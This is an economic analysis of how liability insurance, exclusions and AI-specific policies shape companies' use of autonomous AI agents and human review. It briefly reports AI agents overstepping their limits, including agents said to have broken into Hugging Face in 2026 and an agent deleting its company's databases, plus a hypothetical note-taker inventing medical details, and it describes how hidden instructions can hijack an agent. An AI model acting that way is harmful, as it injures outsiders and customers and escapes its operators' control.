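According to EBSCO's summary, critics of the Price-Anderson Act call it a subsidy that gives nuclear power an unfair advantage over other energy sources. The NRC replies that the Act has cost the public almost nothing, and Trout and colleagues add that it has earned the government a little money. This reply is weak because free fire insurance is valuable to a homeowner even if the house never burns.

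The value of the cap depends on how often accidents exceed it. Operators project that their worst accidents would have an economic cost outside the plant of between $6 billion and $57 billion, depending on the site. The disaster at Fukushima in Japan did more than $200 billion of damage. If a $57 billion accident happened once in every 20,000 years of a reactor's operation, the roughly $41 billion of harm above the cap would average $2 million a year for each reactor, nearly twice the typical premium. If such accidents happened once in 400 years, the average would be about $100 million. That is surely far too high, since the 400-year estimate covers accidents such as Three Mile Island, which did very little damage outside the plant. But nobody can say with confidence where the true average lies between these two figures.

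The Act's defenders have a better argument about compensation. Even without the cap, a company might not pay for all the harm it caused, because it could go bankrupt. Economists call a company judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it might owe. If a power company worth $5 billion caused $20 billion of harm, ordinary liability would give the victims at most $5 billion, probably after years in court. Under the Act they could receive $16.3 billion. Some of it would come later, because operators pay their contributions in instalments, but the victims would still be much better off. The cap mainly protects companies rich enough to pay more than it requires.

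It is harder to argue that the liability cap made reactors safer. The parts of the system that plausibly did were those that left someone with something to lose, such as inspections by insurers who would have to pay for accidents, operators' liability for one another's accidents and the cost to an operator of wrecking its own plant. A cap on its own weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents. The best case for the cap is that companies would not have entered the industry without it. There would then have been no nuclear accidents, but power companies would probably have burned more coal, which also kills people.

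Congress expected from the start that the industry would one day need less help. The federal indemnity for large reactors did end, but the liability cap remains. In 2021 the NRC recommended renewing the Act for only 10 years so that Congress could reconsider it in light of new reactor designs. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065, 108 years after it was first passed.

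## Whether insurers make their customers more careful

A nuclear operator that causes an accident loses its own reactor, so it has good reason to be careful however much liability insurance it holds. The travel company with the refund desk has less at stake, so moral hazard is a bigger problem.

Without insurance, the company would keep its 30-cent automated check, which prevents four harmful errors in every 10,000 requests and so saves $2 a request in damages. With full cover at a fixed premium, it could switch the check off, save 30 cents a request and leave the insurer to pay for the damages. Harmful errors would then rise from 20 to 100 a year.

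### The insurer's tools

The simplest remedy is a deductible. If the company paid the first $1,000 of each loss, switching off the check would cost it another 40 cents a request in deductibles, more than the 30 cents it would save, so it would keep the check. A $500 deductible would be too small, because it would add only 20 cents a request.

An insurer that can see whether the check is running can charge more when it is off. With the $500 deductible, each request handled without the check costs the insurer another $1.80 in claims. If the insurer adds that to the premium, the company no longer gains by switching off the check. The insurer can also make the check a condition of cover, monitor the agent during the year, or refuse to insure a company that won't use the check. After a loss, it can refuse to pay a policyholder who lied on the application form. According to the Cato Institute's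 *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, insurers often accept the answers without verifying them and investigate only the policyholders who later claim, which is much cheaper than verifying every form.

### Insurers as regulators

In *Outsourcing regulation* (2012), Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers can use these tools to regulate safety, sometimes better than governments or courts do. An insurer learns from a large number of claims and loses money if it misjudges a risk, whereas an official's pay doesn't depend on being right. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and take business from its rivals. A regulator typically orders every building of some kind to have sprinklers, but an insurer can offer a discount for them and let each owner decide whether they are worth the money.

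Some of Ben-Shahar and Logue's best evidence concerns precautions that protect other people. Car insurers often take 20 per cent off the premium for LoJack, a transmitter that helps to recover stolen cars. LoJack also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars. An owner has no reason to pay for that benefit, but an insurer that also covers the neighbours' cars does. Ben-Shahar and Logue also cite some direct evidence that workplaces became safer when workers' compensation insurers based each employer's premium on its own claims, especially at larger firms. Much of the rest of their evidence shows only that insurers use tools such as factory inspections, not that these tools improve safety.

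Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 against the claim that insurers make their customers more careful. As Trout reports, they regard a deductible as an absence of insurance. The travel company is careful about the first $1,000 because that money is uninsured.

They also doubt that competition rewards prevention. Suppose the company's insurer could spend $50,000 to improve the refund desk and cut expected claims from $80,000 a year to $40,000. At the next renewal, a rival that spent nothing could offer a premium based on the lower figure. If the company switched, the first insurer would have spent $50,000 to save $40,000, so it probably won't invest, even though the improvement would pay for itself in 15 months. Trout cites supporting research on home insurance in Switzerland, where insurers with a monopoly spend more on preventing losses.

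The two sides also disagree about what to compare insurance with. Insurance has a *net regulatory effect* when insurers' efforts to prevent losses reduce harm by more than the moral hazard from their cover increases it, so the comparison is with the same firms uninsured. The table shows two hypothetical versions of the travel company. One knows its agent's true error rate. The other believes errors are ten times rarer than they are, so it thinks the automated check is a waste of money. Once insured, both versions stop using the check and stop following up complaints, which adds 20 errors a year.

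| Harmful errors a year | Well-informed managers | Overconfident managers |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 20 | 100 |
| Insured, and the insurer does nothing | 120 | 120 |
| Insured, and the insurer sends a questionnaire | 110 | 110 |
| Insured, and the insurer requires the check and the follow-up | 20 | 20 |

The strict insurer prevents 80 errors a year at the overconfident company, but at the well-informed company it only offsets the extra errors that its own cover would have caused. An insurer that sends a questionnaire can truthfully claim to prevent ten errors a year at either company, but the holidaymakers would be safer if neither company had bought insurance. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts that sceptics "have a point" when they describe insurers' efforts as a patch for a problem that insurance created.

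Research on driving shows how easily people can seem to disagree about this when they are answering different questions. Trout cites one study that found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance, and another in which drivers who let their insurer monitor them, in the hope of a discount, became 30 per cent safer. Both may be right, because buying insurance could make people drive worse and monitoring could then make them drive better. That would not tell us whether monitored drivers are safer than they would be with no insurance.

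### When insurers can do better than no insurance

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an AI insurance start-up, but says it did not fund his research. His December 2025 model starts with a firm that takes the right amount of care. He subtracts the care lost to existing distortions in the firm's incentives, such as overconfidence, and then to moral hazard, and adds back the care gained through the insurer's efforts. Insurance can have a net regulatory effect only if the firm was taking too little care before it was insured.

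Firms may take too little care for many reasons besides overconfidence. A company that pays for safety research may see its rivals copy the results. Managers may expect to change jobs before a rare accident happens. A company losing money may cut its safety budget to survive, although one that mainly fears a ruinous accident may overspend on safety.

Insurers can do more to make a firm careful when its potential victims are strangers to it. People who buy a dangerous power tool can warn others or switch brands, so the manufacturer has some reason to make it safe even without liability. People who live downstream of a leaking waste plant can't put that pressure on it because they don't buy anything from it. Insurers can also do more about rare disasters, because people tend to treat very small probabilities as zero, and a young firm may never have seen a disaster.

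Even then, the insurer has to make the effort to prevent losses. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. He finds that mutuals prevent losses better than insurers with outside investors. He also finds that specialists do well, and Abraham and Schwarcz agree. Insurers do badly with harms such as asbestos poisoning, where claims may arrive decades later, when the firm responsible no longer exists.

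Studies of pollution fit this pattern. Insurance against small, frequent pollution seems to have increased harm in some cases and reduced it slightly in others. Insurance against large accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm. The studies cover different industries and countries, so size may not be the only reason for the difference.

Trout concludes that insurance is most likely to reduce harm when it covers catastrophic accidents to third parties. He doesn't expect insurers to offer AI developers much of that cover voluntarily, so he proposes that the law require it. The requirement would be designed to encourage a specialised insurer or a mutual, and to stop developers from using an insurer they own that covers only them.

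The refund desk is at the opposite extreme, with small, frequent errors that hurt the company's own customers. One of Trout's examples of this kind of accident is a consumer who suffers minor harm from an AI model's faulty advice. His framework implies that insurers will do little to prevent these errors, although he and his co-authors have elsewhere called losses of this size the "bread and butter" of AI insurance.

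### What happened with cyber insurance

The nearest precedent is cyber insurance, which covers the costs of hacking and data theft. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, trace it to 2002, when California passed the first American law requiring companies to report breaches of personal information. People who learned that their data had been stolen began to sue, and insurers began to cover the legal bills. In a 2015 survey by the Ponemon Institute, those bills averaged $1.07 million for each company with a breach, compared with $170,000 for notifying people.

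In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to expand the cyber-insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked, reward them with lower premiums and update their advice every year, whereas a government might take many years to pass one regulation. This applied to computer security a theory that Ben-Shahar and Logue published the same year.

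The market grew, but the rest of the plan largely failed. Insurers relied on long questionnaires. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Better inspections required experts and money. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers feared annoyed clients would switch to a competitor with an easier form. Most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so improving its security often didn't lower what a company paid.

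In 2019 and 2020, insurers faced an unexpected surge in claims for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Insurers doubled or tripled many premiums in response. Insurance may have made the problem worse. Trout lists ransomware cover among the kinds of insurance that can encourage an outsider to cause the loss, since criminals can expect more money from a victim whose insurer will pay.

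Insurers have since become stricter. According to Trout, they now scan policyholders' systems continuously, with help from cloud providers, and agree on requiring multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection, which is software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard and dates their influence to the 2010s. Insurers may well have helped, but companies also had good reason to adopt the practice after seeing ransomware shut down their competitors.

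It is hard to say how much harm the new requirements have prevented. Trout notes that cyber insurers now have their loss ratios (claims as a share of premiums) under control. That shows they charge enough, but not that attacks are rarer. If an insurer raises a premium from $100 to $200 while average claims rise from $80 to $100, its loss ratio falls from 80 per cent to 50 per cent even though losses have grown by a quarter. Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers' own files often omit which safeguards a company had in place, partly because the lawyers who oversee investigations worry that the information could help someone sue. In 2022 the government finally passed a law to collect such data itself.

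Trout replies that even crude premiums restrain a company if they rise with the amount of risky activity. If the travel company's insurer charges 60 cents for every request the agent handles, the company won't give the agent requests that save only 50 cents. But if the insurer sets the premium by revenue and industry, as cyber insurers mostly did, the company can hand over another 100,000 requests without paying more. The premium would then discourage neither carelessness nor autonomy. Trout's argument therefore works for AI agents only if insurers measure how much their policyholders use the agents.

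### What insurers have reason to require of AI agents

An insurer can examine an AI agent more easily than a company's whole computer network. It can try to trick the agent thousands of times before selling a policy, at little cost and without hurting anyone. Trout also wants insurers to require policyholders to meet a safety standard. AIUC publishes one for AI agents, AIUC-1, and its founders, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, have a commercial interest in the idea. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, which they wrote with Trout, compares the idea to the insurance that rewarded safer building in eighteenth-century Philadelphia.

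Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the mistakes of cyber insurers. Most insurers lack the staff to audit AI systems, and policyholders will again prefer insurers that ask fewer questions. Experts also disagree about which safeguards work, so a standard may require the wrong ones. Schwarcz and Wolff are more hopeful about risks that leave a good public record, such as autonomous vehicle crashes.

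Even if insurers test agents thoroughly, they won't necessarily require less autonomy, because a competitive insurer can insist on a safeguard only if it prevents more in claims than it costs. The clerk who reads refund decisions costs too much for ordinary requests. But if an error on an unusual request would cost $100,000, having her read it would save the insurer about $8 on average at an extra cost of $1.70, so it makes sense to require her approval for such requests. If 200 of the 200,000 requests a year were of this kind, the agent would still handle the other 199,800 alone.

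Logs are even easier to demand, because they cost almost nothing to keep and help the insurer work out whether the agent caused a loss. Insurers therefore have reason to ask for tests, spending limits and good records, and to ask for human approval only where a single mistake is very expensive. Under those terms, agents would do most tasks without human approval, but their actions would be better documented.

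The market for certificates also discourages strict limits on autonomy. Trout says start-ups such as AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch are growing because businesses don't know whether to trust new AI products. A vendor buys a certificate or a policy to reassure those businesses. The vendor would benefit much less from a certificate that required a person to approve everything its agent does.

*Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a research memo, warns that insured AI companies may choose safeguards that are easy to display over ones that reduce the danger, and may release systems with greater autonomy because someone else shares the losses. The argument rests on general theory, without data on insured AI companies. The memo also argues that deductibles, risk-based premiums and inspections can limit both problems, though inspections depend on whether insurers will pay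 for them.

### Where insurers' interests differ from society's

Ben-Shahar and Logue acknowledge that insurers' incentives sometimes conflict with society's. They argue that insurers have reason to promote safety partly because safer policyholders pay lower premiums, which brings in more business. Wanting more business also gives insurers a stake in the growth of the activity they insure. If the travel company's agent makes half as many errors per request but handles four times as many requests, harmful errors double, and so does the insurer's $40,000 margin over expected claims. The insurer profits whether or not the extra requests are worth the added harm.

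Some scholars go further and accuse insurers of deliberately increasing risks to raise demand for insurance, though Trout notes that others dispute this. The accusation seems implausible as a general account, because most of what insurers do with their policyholders is meant to reduce losses.

Insurers also ignore losses that they don't have to pay. In American states with no-fault car insurance, people hurt in crashes claim mainly from their own insurers. An insurer there has reason to favor heavy cars, which protect the people inside, and little reason to care that they do more damage to other people. Liability insurance corrects this by making the driver's insurer pay for the people the driver hits. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025), which contains researchers' comments on a California policy report, warns for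 the same reason that insurance probably won't make AI companies bear the costs of their harms unless the law makes them liable.

Even with liability, an insurer can save money by preventing lawsuits instead of accidents. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that had been hacked, because the findings might prove negligence. This helped the company's defense in court but made another hack more likely. He also cites research showing that employment insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits and did less to improve workplaces. An AI insurer might similarly want detailed logs to set the premium, but later wish the logs didn't exist if a customer's lawyer asks to see them.

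Negligence law makes this worse. If courts require the automated check, the insurer wants every policyholder to use it. But the insurer would save nothing if someone invented a better check, because policyholders who use the required one already owe nothing for the errors it misses. Trout thinks an insurer covering a whole industry might even oppose research into better checks. Courts tend to judge a company's care by what is normal in its industry, so once some companies adopted a better check, the insurer could have to pay for the errors of those that hadn't.

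## Which AI risks insurers exclude and which they cover

An insurer can ask for tests and logs only if it knows it is insuring an AI agent, and it usually doesn't know. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 per cent of the AI risks insurers cover are in policies that neither explicitly include nor explicitly exclude them. The estimate appears in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which reprints an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article.

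Silent cover is cover that exists only because an older policy does not mention AI. Liability policies cover broad categories such as "occurrences" or "wrongful acts", which, according to an article in the National Law Review, include new risks until the insurer adds an exclusion. Under affirmative cover, the insurer names AI losses in the policy and charges for them. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares silent AI cover with "silent cyber", which refers to cyberattack losses that fell under policies written without them in mind. The idea of silent cyber emerged after the NotPetya attack of 2017, and Lloyd's of London then made insurers in part of its property market choose whether to include or exclude cyber losses.

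Silent cover does little to restrain autonomy because, as with a premium set by revenue, the premium doesn't rise when a company uses its agent more. If the travel company's ordinary policy for faulty services pays for the agent's mistakes above a $1,000 deductible, each further request costs the company only 40 cents in checks and deductibles. The company therefore gains by handing over even the small requests that save 50 cents each. Until claims push the premium up, the insurer pays for most of the harm without having charged for it.

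Silent cover is least dependable when an agent acts alone. The National Law Review article describes a hypothetical case in which an AI note-taker invents a detail from a consultation and the patient dies after a wrong diagnosis. If a doctor read the note and missed the error, malpractice insurance should pay. If nobody read the note before it filled in a prescription, the insurer can argue that no professional made a mistake. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), cyber policies usually require a breach, so they may not pay when a company's own agent deletes its databases with a valid password. Older policies are therefore more likely to pay when a human has reviewed the AI's work, although they weren't designed that way, and a company may not learn this until it makes a claim.

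### The exclusion forms

Most American insurers start from standard forms drafted by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. These forms are the basis for about 82 per cent of American property and casualty policies, according to a law firm cited in PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for harm "arising out of" generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover ordinary claims from outsiders.

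| Form | Where it applies | Harm it removes from cover |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | The general liability coverage | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | The personal and advertising injury coverage only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | The coverage for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Personal and advertising injury includes defamation and some privacy claims. *The coverage gap*, by aicentral, describes a Minnesota solar company that wants more than $110 million from Google because an AI search summary invented a state lawsuit against the company. The first two forms would exclude a claim like this. An insurer that used only CG 40 48 would still pay if a chatbot's bad advice injured someone.

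The definition of generative AI quoted in Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* includes any system that learns from data and can create "content or responses". Trout and colleagues object that this treats a chatbot that waits for the next question the same as an agent that carries out a plan. A second National Law Review article warns that the phrase "arising out of" is also broader than business people expect, because AI need not be the only cause of the harm.

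Yet none of the three forms affects the refund desk, because the woman who cancelled her holiday lost money, which a general liability policy wouldn't have covered even without those forms.

W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, wrote an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' and officers' insurance, fiduciary insurance, and errors-and-omissions insurance, which pays for faulty services. It excludes any claim arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence". According to Insurance Journal (2026), the exclusion extends to a company's failure to notice that someone else's material came from AI, and to the company's own AI procedures. Hamilton Select, another insurer, has a professional liability exclusion for claims "in any way involving" the customer's use of generative AI.

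Under wording this broad, human review probably doesn't restore cover. If the travel company had a clerk review every refund decision and she missed a mistake, the claim would still arise from the use of AI. The company has a reason to prevent errors because it now bears the loss, but its insurer doesn't reward it for supervising the AI.

Courts may narrow these exclusions because they interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer, and policyholders could argue that a definition of AI that includes predictive text is ambiguous. As of July 2026, Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, knew of no leading case on the issue.

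### Filed, approved and in use

An American insurer usually needs a state regulator's approval before it can use a new exclusion. PYMNTS, citing The Information, reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers are among those that applied to exclude AI risks, and that regulators approved more than 80 per cent of the requests. Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't require it to, so the figure doesn't show how many customers lost cover. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions, and a spokesman later said that the company adopts ISO's standard forms automatically. The Wall Street Journal describes AIG and Chubb as having the option to exclude.

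Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. McMullin expected rapid adoption but said its extent would become clear only as policies came up for renewal.

Later reports seem to conflict. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers were still silent on AI. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general liability and errors-and-omissions policies. Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), said insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. Her company aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI, so she benefits if they think they need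 it. All three accounts could be right if exclusions are still uncommon but spreading quickly.

Exclusions may also keep some insurance available. Lam argues that an underwriter who can't exclude AI risk may refuse to insure a company at all. With an exclusion, the company would lose cover for its chatbot but keep it for other risks, such as a customer slipping on the office stairs.

### Policies that name AI

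A company that loses silent cover can try to buy affirmative cover. Four sellers illustrate what is available.

| Seller | What the policy covers | Largest reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | Errors by AI models | $50 million |
| Armilla | Model errors and agent failures | $25 million |
| AIUC | Agent failures, including false answers, data leaks and copyright infringement | $50 million |
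| Testudo | AI liability, mainly for mid-sized companies | Not listed |

The limits for Armilla and AIUC come from Leung and colleagues, and the Munich Re figure comes from its spokesman. Munich Re is one of the world's largest reinsurers and has sold AI cover since 2018. Under its aiSure product, a company promises customers that its AI system will perform to a stated level, and Munich Re backs the promise. The premium depends on volume, so each extra use adds to it, unlike under silent cover. The other three sellers are newer specialists that arrange cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's or elsewhere.

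Before selling a policy, Armilla tests the AI model for weaknesses and examines how the customer manages risk. According to Newsmax, Armilla avoids insuring anything related to medical diagnosis or mental health. AIUC ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. To stay certified, an agent must pass tests every quarter, and its maker must use technical safeguards against false answers, such as filters that compare an answer with its sources.

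Most of these requirements concern how well the agent works alone. Phil Dawson, Armilla's head of AI policy, told Newsmax that companies use advanced AI "to substantially replace human assistance and oversight in decisions". An insurer that sees its customers this way has little reason to require that a person review the agent's decisions.

The limits are reasonably high for an ordinary business. If the travel company's agent made its false promise to 400 customers, a $25 million policy would easily cover their combined loss of $2 million. Standalone policies cost from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand dollars a year, according to PYMNTS. But Trout and colleagues call them expensive, scarce and often narrow, and say the largest deployments need limits 10 to 100 times higher. AI cover added to another policy can be smaller than that policy's overall limit. Infosecurity Magazine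 gives the example of $5 million of cyber cover that might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

### Threats and the policies that match them

Leung and colleagues made the most detailed map of this market, using public material available up to May 2026. They paired each of 55 threats with each of 26 insurance products and exclusions, and three people independently judged all 1,430 pairs. In 969 pairs, the product had no bearing on the threat or the public evidence was too thin. Of the other 461, they judged 52.7 per cent affirmative, 27.5 per cent silent and 19.7 per cent excluded.

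| Position | Examples |
|---|---|
| Several sellers offer affirmative cover | False answers, copyright infringement, leaks of sensitive information, a model whose accuracy decays |
| Mostly silent | Staff using AI tools without permission, attacks that run up a company's AI bill |
| Some insurers exclude it | Drawings and specifications that an architect or engineer produces with AI |
| Outside ordinary private insurance | Lying to investors about AI, failure of a model that many companies share |

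The 52.7 per cent partly reflects the choice of products, since 14 of the 26 are affirmative ones, and a start-up's policy counts as much as a large insurer's. Silent cover can therefore make up about a quarter of the map but, on Aon's estimate, more than 90 per cent of the insured risk. Leung and colleagues also coded what sellers claim in public, and they warn that a count based on the contracts would find much less affirmative cover.

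Sellers also don't concentrate on the threats that occur most often. A companion study by the same group matched the threats to 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products offered affirmative cover for decaying accuracy, which caused none of the incidents, while only three offered it for deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. The mismatch is probably smaller than it appears, because incident reports may miss slow decay. People rarely announce that a model has become slightly worse.

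An AI agent is especially easy to hijack if it can see private data, read material from strangers and send messages out, because a stranger can hide instructions in what it reads. The travel company's agent would have all three abilities if it read customers' emails, looked up their bookings and replied. Leung and colleagues found no insurance product that explicitly covers or excludes this combination, and none that appears to charge for it. They recommend removing one of the three abilities before relying on insurance. Zhu's proposal to base premiums on an agent's permissions would give companies a reason to do so.

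### After the incidents of 2026

When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, insurers had to consider agents that attack outsiders as well as agents that give bad answers. So far, such incidents have led to more arguments about policy wording than claims. In *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, Saini (2026) quotes John Doyle, head of the largest insurance broker, describing "very limited claim activity to date".

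Marsh opposes broad AI exclusions. In October Nick Studer, who runs its insurance brokerage, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step", and said Marsh would advise clients to avoid insurers that did so broadly. Marsh acts for the buyers, so this is partly a negotiating position, but it is large enough to move a lot of business between insurers. Studer also accepted in the letter that autonomous decisions create some new risks.

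Verisk is considering an optional exclusion for AI agents, which could affect autonomy more directly than the January forms did. If the exclusion applied only when an AI system acts, a company might keep its cover by having the system recommend refunds and a person issue them. The company would then have a reason to use human review beyond preventing errors.

Cyber insurers have mostly moved toward covering AI risks rather than excluding them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that leading cyber insurers now state explicitly that a security failure caused by AI still counts as a security failure. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), which the British law firm Stewarts first published in November, says that exclusions that would have hurt a victim in Hugging Face's position are not yet common.

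Stewarts thinks the company operating the agent would find it harder to claim. Its cyber policy may not cover an attack on somebody else. Its errors-and-omissions policy generally requires an allegation that the company did something wrong, such as failing to take reasonable steps to contain the agent. Many policies also exclude intentional harm, and an insurer might argue that the attack was deliberate. Stewarts answers that only people have intentions, so an attack that nobody at the company wanted should not count as intentional. Stewarts reports no court decision on this question for a rogue agent, so an operator can't safely treat its existing policies as permission to let an agent act freely.

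### Going without

Trout and colleagues support their case for insurance with two surveys. In the first, cited in a World Economic Forum article of January 2026, 60 per cent of business leaders said they had "intentionally slowed implementation due to concerns over potential errors and malfunctions" of AI. In the second, published in October 2025 by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, more than 90 per cent of businesses said they wanted insurance for generative AI risks. Trout and colleagues' summary gives no sample size for either survey.

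The 60 per cent figure concerns errors, not insurance. A manager who delayed a launch by two weeks to fix a fault could agree with the statement, and so could one who cancelled the project. The 90 per cent figure is reported without a price for the cover. A company may also want cover because it already uses AI and intends to continue.

Many companies do seem to have kept adopting AI. Trout and colleagues report that business spending on advanced AI grew by more than 300 per cent in 2025. Spending might have grown even faster with better insurance, and some buyers may have assumed that their old policies would pay. A leader can also truthfully say that she slowed down even if her company's use of AI multiplied.

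An exclusion's effect on deployment depends on whether the company notices it. Suppose the travel company is strictly liable and can afford its losses. As before, the agent could handle 200,000 ordinary requests, saving $1.50 on each, and 100,000 small ones, saving 50 cents on each.

| The company's position | What it thinks another request costs | Requests the agent handles | Harmful errors a year |
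|---|---|---|---|
| Silent cover | $0.40 | 300,000 | 30 |
| Affirmative cover priced by the request | $1.00 | 200,000 | 20 |
| No cover, and it knows | $0.80 | 200,000 | 20 |
| No cover, and it doesn't know | $0.40 | 300,000 | 30 |

An informed company that loses silent cover stops using the agent for small requests but keeps using it for the rest. It earns $40,000 a year more on average by going uninsured than by buying the affirmative policy, because it doesn't pay the insurer's loading, but it has to cover the losses in bad years itself.

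The company isn't restrained if it doesn't know it has lost cover. It expects to pay $30,000 a year in deductibles but owes customers $150,000. Its agent makes an error about every 12 days, so it will soon find out. A company whose agent makes one enormous mistake in ten years might not find out until it happens.

If a small company had $1 million and its uninsured agent cost 400 customers $2 million over a weekend, the company would go bankrupt and the customers would recover at most half of their losses. An owner with a healthy business might give up the agent to avoid this risk, but an owner whose business is already failing has less to lose by keeping it. An exclusion can therefore restrain the sounder company while leaving the weaker company's customers without compensation.

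Some companies look for another policy. Dawson described a commercial property firm that tried to insure its AI agent as a regular employee and ended up with a special policy instead. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that the largest AI developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that it "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so he has reason to stress the shortage. The developers have gone on selling their systems without that cover, and the article mentions no company that gave up AI because it couldn't get insurance.

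## When insured autonomy costs less than human review

A company that has found insurance for its agent must still decide whether to keep paying people to check the agent's work. It can pay for both, and a reviewer who catches mistakes lowers the premium. The company should therefore compare the reviewer's cost with the resulting saving on the premium. On the view that insurance licenses autonomy, the company would instead stop paying for review once insurance cost less than review.

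### The break-even error rate

Suppose the travel company has a second agent, which files customers' visa applications. If the agent makes a mistake, border guards turn the traveller away and she loses a $5,000 holiday. The company's terms limit what it owes her to $1,000, which its insurer pays in full. Having a clerk read an application before the agent files it costs $2 and catches 60 per cent of the mistakes.

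Call the cost of review *k*, the share of mistakes the clerk catches *c*, the chance of a mistake *p* and the insured loss from each mistake *L*. Let *t* be the loading as a fraction of expected claims. Without the clerk, the premium on each application is *(1 + t)pL*. She prevents a share *c* of the claims, so she lowers the premium by *(1 + t)cpL*. The company gains by paying her only while *k* is less than that, which makes the break-even error rate

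$$p^* = \frac{k}{(1+t)\,c\,L}$$

With a loading of 40 per cent, the break-even error rate is 2 ÷ (1.4 × 0.6 × 1,000), or about 1 in 420. If the agent gets one application in 100 wrong, the clerk saves the company $8.40 per application, more than the $2 she costs. If it gets one in 1,000 wrong, she saves only 84 cents, and the company does better without her.

Buying insurance can raise or lower the error rate at which a company drops the clerk. A large company that carried the risk itself would pay no loading, so preventing a loss would save it less, and it would drop her sooner, at 1 in 300. A small company that feared bankruptcy might treat each $1,000 loss as if it cost $3,000, and keep her until the error rate fell to 1 in 900. If it then bought cover, it would keep her only until 1 in 420. At any error rate between 1 in 420 and 1 in 900, buying cover would therefore lead the small company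 to end human review. Critics of insurance have this effect in mind, but it occurs only at firms that feared bankruptcy.

The formula also assumes that the insurer charges less when there is a clerk. If the premium depends only on the company's revenue and industry, she saves the company nothing, whatever the agent's error rate. A $250 deductible would restore some of her value, but only if the agent got more than 1 application in 75 wrong. Insurers may also be giving companies credit for checks that don't exist, and a company whose insurer already assumes it is careful won't pay more when it stops checking. Trout and colleagues cite one survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one business in five claimed a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

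### When society would keep the clerk

The traveller at the border loses $5,000 and recovers $1,000. The other $4,000 appears in nobody's premium. If *H* stands for this uninsured harm, review is worth its cost to everyone together until the error rate falls to

$$p^*_{\text{social}} = \frac{k}{c\,[(1+t)L + H]}$$

which is about 1 in 1,620. (This counts the loading as a real cost, because it mostly pays for administration and capital. Without it the figure is 1 in 1,500.) Between 1 in 420 and 1 in 1,620, the company drops a review that society would keep.

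Suppose the agent files 100,000 applications a year and gets 100 of them wrong. The clerk costs $200,000 and catches 60 mistakes, which takes $84,000 off the premium. The company saves $116,000 by letting her go. But travellers lose another $240,000, so the decision costs more than it saves overall, even though the insurer has priced its own risk correctly.

| Change to the example | Company drops review below | Society would drop it below |
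|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 420 | 1 in 1,620 |
| Review costs $3 | 1 in 280 | 1 in 1,080 |
| Clerk catches 30 per cent | 1 in 210 | 1 in 810 |
| Clerk catches 90 per cent | 1 in 630 | 1 in 2,430 |
| Loading falls to 10 per cent | 1 in 330 | 1 in 1,530 |
| Loading rises to 100 per cent | 1 in 600 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Policy pays at most $500 a claim, company pays the rest | 1 in 360 | 1 in 1,560 |
| Policy pays at most $500 a claim, company can't pay the rest | 1 in 210 | 1 in 1,560 |

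Wages and catch rates move both thresholds by the same proportion, so the ratio between them stays the same. In the original example, the company's threshold is nearly four times society's, whatever the clerk earns. Only the loading, the limit and the harm outside the premium change that ratio. Better reviewers delay the disagreement between the company and its customers, but a higher limit on what the company owes customers would bring the two thresholds closer together.

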